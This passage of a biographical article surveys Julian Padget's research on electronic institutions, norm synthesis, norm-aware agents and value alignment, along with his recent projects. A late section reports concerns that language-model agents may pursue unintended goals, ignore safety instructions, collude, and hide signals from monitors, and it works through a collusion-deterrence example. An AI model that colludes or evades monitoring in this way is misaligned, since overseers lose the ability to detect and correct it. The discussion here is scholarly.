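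On its first run, the program added the VIP exemption but deleted the condition with the wrong variable name instead of correcting it. Agents then counted as downloading any block that anybody held, whether or not they had asked for it. This satisfied the designer's example, which ruled out violations only for the downloads it listed. After seeing the unwanted violations, the designer tightened the example to allow only Alice's violation at step 6, and misuse only at that step. The next run corrected the variable name, kept the exemption and added a rule for misuse. It took 23 seconds on an ordinary iMac.

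The test had few rules and a known right answer, so it shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how it would cope with a large institution. The failed first run is at least as informative, because it shows that the smallest repair that fits the examples may be one that nobody wants. Corapi and colleagues proved that the method converges on the intended rules in what they called an ideal case, where the designer supplies a complete set of examples and the rules can be expressed in the forms the designer allows. If the designer allows more forms, the right rule is more likely to be among them, but the search takes longer. The designer also has to choose among the proposed repairs. Tingting Li later worked with Padget and others to extend the method to conflicts between institutions, such as when one obliges an agent to do something that another does not permit.

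### Agents that take norms into account

An agent that learns of an obligation has to fit it in with its other tasks. To address this, Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014), in *N-Jason*, worked with researchers from Nottingham to extend Jason, a platform for agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions. An N-Jason agent can recognise a norm that it did not know when it started, and takes norms into account when deciding what to do next. According to *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, the design builds on earlier work by Natasha Alechina, one of the Nottingham researchers, and others, and assigns deadlines and priorities to events and plans.

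Suppose an agent has a job that takes four minutes when an obligation arrives that takes three minutes and is due in five. If the agent does the job first, it will miss the obligation's deadline. Doing the obligation first finishes both by minute seven, which is soon enough if the job is due at minute eight. If the job is due at minute six, the agent cannot meet both deadlines and has to choose by priority. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) discusses N-Jason among designs that mostly keep agents from breaking norms, rather than those in which an agent weighs the penalty.

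Padget worked on the second kind too. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) gave every goal a value and every norm a penalty for breaking it, then used answer set programming to find the plans with the highest total value after penalties. In their example, an agent draws up plans for people responding to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18. One norm requires the agent to stop distributing water for a time if it detects poison, and the penalty for breaking that norm is 10.

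The arithmetic is easy to follow, but the choice of plan depends on the numbers. If stopping the water meant losing the hospital, a plan that kept the poisoned water flowing would score 25 − 10 = 15 for the hospital and a plan that obeyed the norm would score nothing for it, so the dangerous plan would be optimal. In the example, people make the final decision and could reject that plan. An agent acting alone would need a much higher penalty, or a rule that no goal could outweigh.

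### Where norms come from

In all this work, a designer writes the norms, with or without help from a program. Andreasa Morris-Martin, a doctoral student at Bath, worked with De Vos and Padget on how the agents themselves might supply the norms. They began with a survey, which they published in 2019 and summarised in Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), *Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*. The survey compared two fields that study norms but mean different things by the word.

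In research on norm emergence, a norm is a habit that spreads. Simulated agents try out actions and learn from one another, and they may all end up driving on the left, for example, without any agent stating a rule. Researchers usually say a norm has emerged once a chosen percentage of agents follow it. In research on normative systems, which includes Padget's, a norm is an explicit statement that agents can read and reason about. Explicit norms are clearer than habits, because agents may disagree about what a habitual norm is, but they can become outdated as circumstances change, while habits adapt without a central authority.

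Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, proposed combining the two. An agent asks for a change when it has trouble with the current norms, for example when it finds that two norms conflict, that breaking a norm is repeatedly the rational choice, or that a different norm would give a better result. The request goes to a "synthesizer", a specialised agent that knows the domain and monitors some of the participants. The synthesizer drafts a new or revised norm, all the synthesizers vote on it, and an "Oracle" gives final approval. The norm then enters the institution, and agents learn of it and decide whether to adopt it. It counts as having emerged when enough agents have adopted it.

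Morris-Martin and colleagues based the proposal on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Two of Ostrom's principles are that the people affected by rules should help change them and that rules should suit local conditions. The framework only partly meets the first, because ordinary agents can petition for a change but have no vote. The researchers limited the agents' role because ordinary agents would not normally know enough about the domain and the system's history to draft good norms, and requiring such knowledge would exclude simpler agents. The researchers also warned that taking people out of the process carries risks.

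The framework was proposed in a position paper and had not been tested. The 2011 paper on the repair method had also left open whether the method could work while an institution was running. Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues worked with Oliver Ray on both questions in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (2023). They wrote a set of norms in InstAL and used XHAIL, a program that learns logical rules from examples, to revise them when conflicts arose. In their case study, a version of the logician Marek Sergot's room scenario, the revised norms resolved the conflicts. This shows that agents can trigger a revision of explicit norms at run time, but a single small scenario cannot show whether the process would stay stable with many agents asking for incompatible changes. De Vos was still presenting the work in November 2025, in a talk called *Evolving Normative Systems: Adapt or Become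 Irrelevant*.

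## Value alignment, public evidence and present role at Bath

InstAL can compute what a set of norms permits and when someone has broken one, but not whether the norms serve the people who have to live with them. Padget has worked on that problem since at least 2016 with Pablo Noriega, Harko Verhagen of Stockholm University and Mark d'Inverno of Goldsmiths, University of London. They treat it as a form of value alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour consistent with the values of the people it affects.

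In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2023) began with computer scientist Stuart Russell's challenge to build systems that are provably aligned with human values. They narrowed it to online institutions, where people and programs interact only through an interface that enforces the rules. They counted Uber and Amazon as examples.

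Noriega and colleagues assumed that an online institution has no access to its participants' reasoning, and that some participants may be incompetent or malevolent. The institution still controls which actions take effect, on what conditions and at what cost. Designers can therefore build values into the rules and check the results against the record of what has happened, whoever wrote the agents. The four researchers concentrated on the rules, but they identified a second place to build in values, the decision-making of agents that work for the institution, such as one that enforces its norms.

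They described an online institution as having three parts: the relevant piece of the world, the rules, and the technology that runs them. The parts have to change together. For instance, when a passenger buys a train ticket, the purchase must count as a sale under the rules, and the database must record it as one. If the two don't match, checking the database reveals little about what happened to the passenger.

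### From a value to a rule

For a worked example, the 2023 paper refers readers to *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2022), which describes an invented ticket service called Easyrider. A railway company owns the service and an engineer builds it. Its users are human passengers and travel agencies, which are software agents that buy and resell tickets. The owner, the engineer and the users each state an ultimate goal, such as filling trains or buying a ticket, and the values that should guide how they reach it.

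One of the passengers' values is flexibility, which is too vague to program. The designers first interpret it as a goal, letting passengers buy tickets at the last minute, and then look for ways to achieve it, such as later deadlines and ticket machines at stations. The later deadline becomes a norm that lets passengers buy or return a ticket until five minutes before departure. The machines give passengers a new action, which needs further rules and perhaps equipment for checking printed tickets, so the owner has to decide whether the machines are worth the cost. Finally, the designers choose what to measure and the threshold for success.

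| Value | Held by | Means | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Passengers | Later deadlines, ticket machines | Tickets sold close to departure | More than 10% of sales |
| Accountability and transparency | Users and owner | Reports of relevant transactions | Reports issued | At least those the law requires |
| Adequate return on investment | Owner | Attractive fares, marketing, extra carriages when needed | Seats occupied | 60–80% of each carriage |
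| Support for sustainable development goals | Owner | Banners and messages | Awareness of the benefits of trains | An increase |

In the 2023 paper, Noriega and colleagues stated the check in general terms. They assumed that alignment with a value can be measured from the state of the institution, meaning the facts that hold in it at a given time. Each goal i has a function fᵢ, which gives the degree to which a state s satisfies that goal, and a minimum acceptable score. The satisfaction of a value v combines the scores of all its goals:

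Fᵥ(s) = Aᵥ(f₁(s), …, fₙ(s))

Aᵥ might be a weighted average, for example, but the stakeholders have to agree on it. If an action changes the state from s to s′, its effect on goal i is fᵢ(s′) − fᵢ(s). The researchers called a system "provably aligned" if it passes an objective check of this kind, which need not be a formal proof.

Suppose an Easyrider train has five carriages of 80 seats and carries 300 passengers, so it is 75% full. The five-minute rule attracts another 40, who all buy late. They account for 12% of the 340 sales, which satisfies the passengers' goal, but the train is now 85% full and fails the owner's. With a sixth carriage, the train is 71% full and meets both goals if the passengers spread out evenly.

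Meeting the thresholds shows only that the rules are effective. The stakeholders also compare costs and side effects, since a different set of rules might work as well without adding a carriage. Each group then judges the result by its own values, which may differ from those all the groups agreed on. A group that is still dissatisfied can send the designers back through the earlier steps.

Easyrider is a toy example with no real passengers or sales. It shows that designers can turn a value into a rule and a test, but provides no evidence that a system built this way would serve people better.

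### Conscientious design

The group's approach, which it calls conscientious design, began with online life in general. In *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2016) were concerned with forums, social media, online commerce and games, which they thought were affecting how people act together and see themselves. The focus later moved to AI. In *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) argued that communities of people and increasingly autonomous programs were starting to behave like human societies and would need reliable governance, as human societies do.

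The method draws on value-sensitive design, an established approach to bringing human values into the design of computer systems. The group took the idea of reusable design patterns from the architect Christopher Alexander. It also adopted the view of W. Edwards Deming, a writer on quality management, that maintenance and improvement continue for as long as a system is in use. The account of institutions comes partly from Douglass North, whose definition had also guided the fish market and Carrel.

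Conscientious design sorts values into three categories. Thoroughness covers technical quality, such as reliability and security. Mindfulness covers the needs of the people the system affects, including those who never use it. Responsibility covers the system's wider effects and questions such as liability. The categories are broad and are mainly useful as a checklist. For example, an engineer who had listed only speed and security would notice that they had listed nothing under mindfulness.

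### Objections

A method for building values into a system has to settle whose values to use. In the 2022 paper, Noriega and colleagues gave the owner, the engineer and the users a say at different times. The owner's values take priority in the decision to launch the system, the users' values take priority when everyone evaluates it, and the owner's take priority again when a new version is released. The owner also makes the final decision. People who live in the cities the trains serve have no part in the decisions, although the trains affect them. The mindfulness and responsibility categories cover these people's interests, but somebody else has to raise those interests for them.

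The researchers propose to resolve disagreement through participation and compromise. Designers can also measure something else that matters to the dissatisfied group, or stakeholders can change the weights on their values or accept lower thresholds. The extra measurement may lead to better rules, but lowering a threshold turns a failure into a pass without changing anything for the passengers, and a railway company that makes the final decision could insist on it. The 2023 paper lists stakeholders' ability to reach consensus among its assumptions, so the method does not address the hardest part of many real disputes.

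The method also covers only what happens within the institution. Suppose a travel agency buys up cheap Easyrider tickets and sells them privately at double the price. Easyrider records an ordinary purchase, and its measures may even improve. The researchers required an online institution to be compatible with the law, technology and social practices around it, and to admit only information it has requested or accepted. These requirements help the institution work properly in its surroundings, but give it no power over a private sale. The designers could extend the rules to cover resale if they knew about it and could observe it.

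A measurement may also fail to capture the value. More than 10% of Easyrider's passengers might buy late because the website is so bad that they wait for the machine at the station. Others may like being able to buy late but seldom do so, and the sales figures would miss the benefit to them. In one version of accountability, the 2022 paper treats the value as satisfied in advance if the right mechanism exists and enforcement is strict. That is a weak test, because such a mechanism may still fail to hold anyone to account.

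In their 2023 paper, Noriega and colleagues described their position as a weak form of consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine what is right. They equated a value with a set of goals only within one institution, and only by agreement among its stakeholders, so they did not claim that flexibility means late sales in general. They also expected designers to revise the measures repeatedly. This is a reasonable reply where users can see that a measure is wrong and have the standing to say so, but it helps less with harms that no one has thought to measure. They presented their work as a method for designing particular systems and said it was not a general solution to value alignment.

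### Institutions for current AI agents

Other researchers have begun to make a similar case about agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argued that training alone cannot ensure that such agents behave well. A model may acquire goals its developers did not intend, and may disregard safety instructions that conflict with its goals. Models that behave well separately may also collude when they interact, which tests of each model on its own would miss.

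Pierucci and colleagues therefore proposed governing the whole group of agents with a "governance graph", which specifies who can act, what can be observed, which actions bring penalties, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. The agents are monitored while they run, and rewards and penalties are meant to make following the rules each agent's best option.

A companion paper applies the idea to a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which competing firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Suppose there are two agents, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus total output. If they compete, each produces 40 units and earns 1,600. If they collude, each produces 30, the price rises from 40 to 60, and each earns 1,800. Collusion earns each agent an extra 200, so a monitor that catches it half the time can deter it with any fine above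 400. If the agents hide it well enough to be caught only one time in ten, the fine has to exceed 2,000.

Detection is therefore as important as the penalty, and Pierucci and colleagues cited research on models that hide signals to each other in innocent-looking messages. Hidden signals are more awkward for an online institution than a private sale is, because the messages go through its interface and it records every one, yet it may still miss the agreement they contain.

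The two proposals differ mainly in emphasis. Pierucci and colleagues worried most about agents that deceive, and wanted penalties that would deter them from breaking the rules. Padget and his co-authors gave more attention to deciding what the rules should be. Penalties do not settle that question, because a market could deter every violation and still have rules that served only its owner.

The 2026 paper belongs to the line of research that Padget joined in the 1990s. It cites work by Noriega and Verhagen and a 2002 paper on an editor for ISLANDER, the language that Padget had helped to design a year earlier. It cites nothing by Padget, so it is evidence that the debate about current AI agents now includes electronic institutions, but not that his own work has directly influenced that debate.

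### Evidence to Parliament

Padget submitted written evidence to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's inquiry into the government's use of AI. The committee published its report, *Use of AI in Government*, on 26 March 2025. The report lists his submission as UAIG0021, one of 37. The committee said it had drawn on the written evidence, and the report's footnotes cite about half of the submissions individually, but not his.

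### Recent projects and present post

Padget's recent projects range well beyond norms. The University of Bath's research profile lists one that he and De Vos led from June 2023 to March 2024, on a model and architecture for "multi-context, value-aware agents". It is the closest to the alignment papers, although it starts from the agent rather than the institution. From July 2022 to the end of 2023, he led a project with the British Board of Film Classification, which rates films by age. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, funded it.

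Energy has been his most sustained applied subject. In 2016 he contributed to published datasets on smart meters and on energy use in buildings. In 2024 he, Furong Li and a colleague published a paper on open data for modelling how electric vehicles will affect local electricity networks, and in 2025 he and nine co-authors published another on whether the energy sector needs a shared data infrastructure. From October 2025 to March 2026 he was a co-investigator on a project about using AI in the operation of energy networks and in investment decisions.

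A research council grant also supported his part in a working group meeting of CEN, the European standards organisation, in Vienna in August 2025. His other publications since 2020 include work on sleep and on kidney cancer, and he helped supervise research on sword fighting in virtual reality.

The University of Bath's staff directory still listed Padget as a Reader in the Department of Computer Science in April 2026. His teaching interests include intelligent agents and compilers, the subject of his early career. He also helps run ART-AI, Bath's doctoral training centre in accountable, responsible and transparent AI, where De Vos is director of training. In August 2026, ART-AI's *Our Staff* page listed him as a supervisor and the management team member who leads its theme on innovations in AI technologies. It described his current research as policy modelling, legal reasoning, and the safety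 and transparency of AI systems, both those that use explicit rules and those that learn from data.
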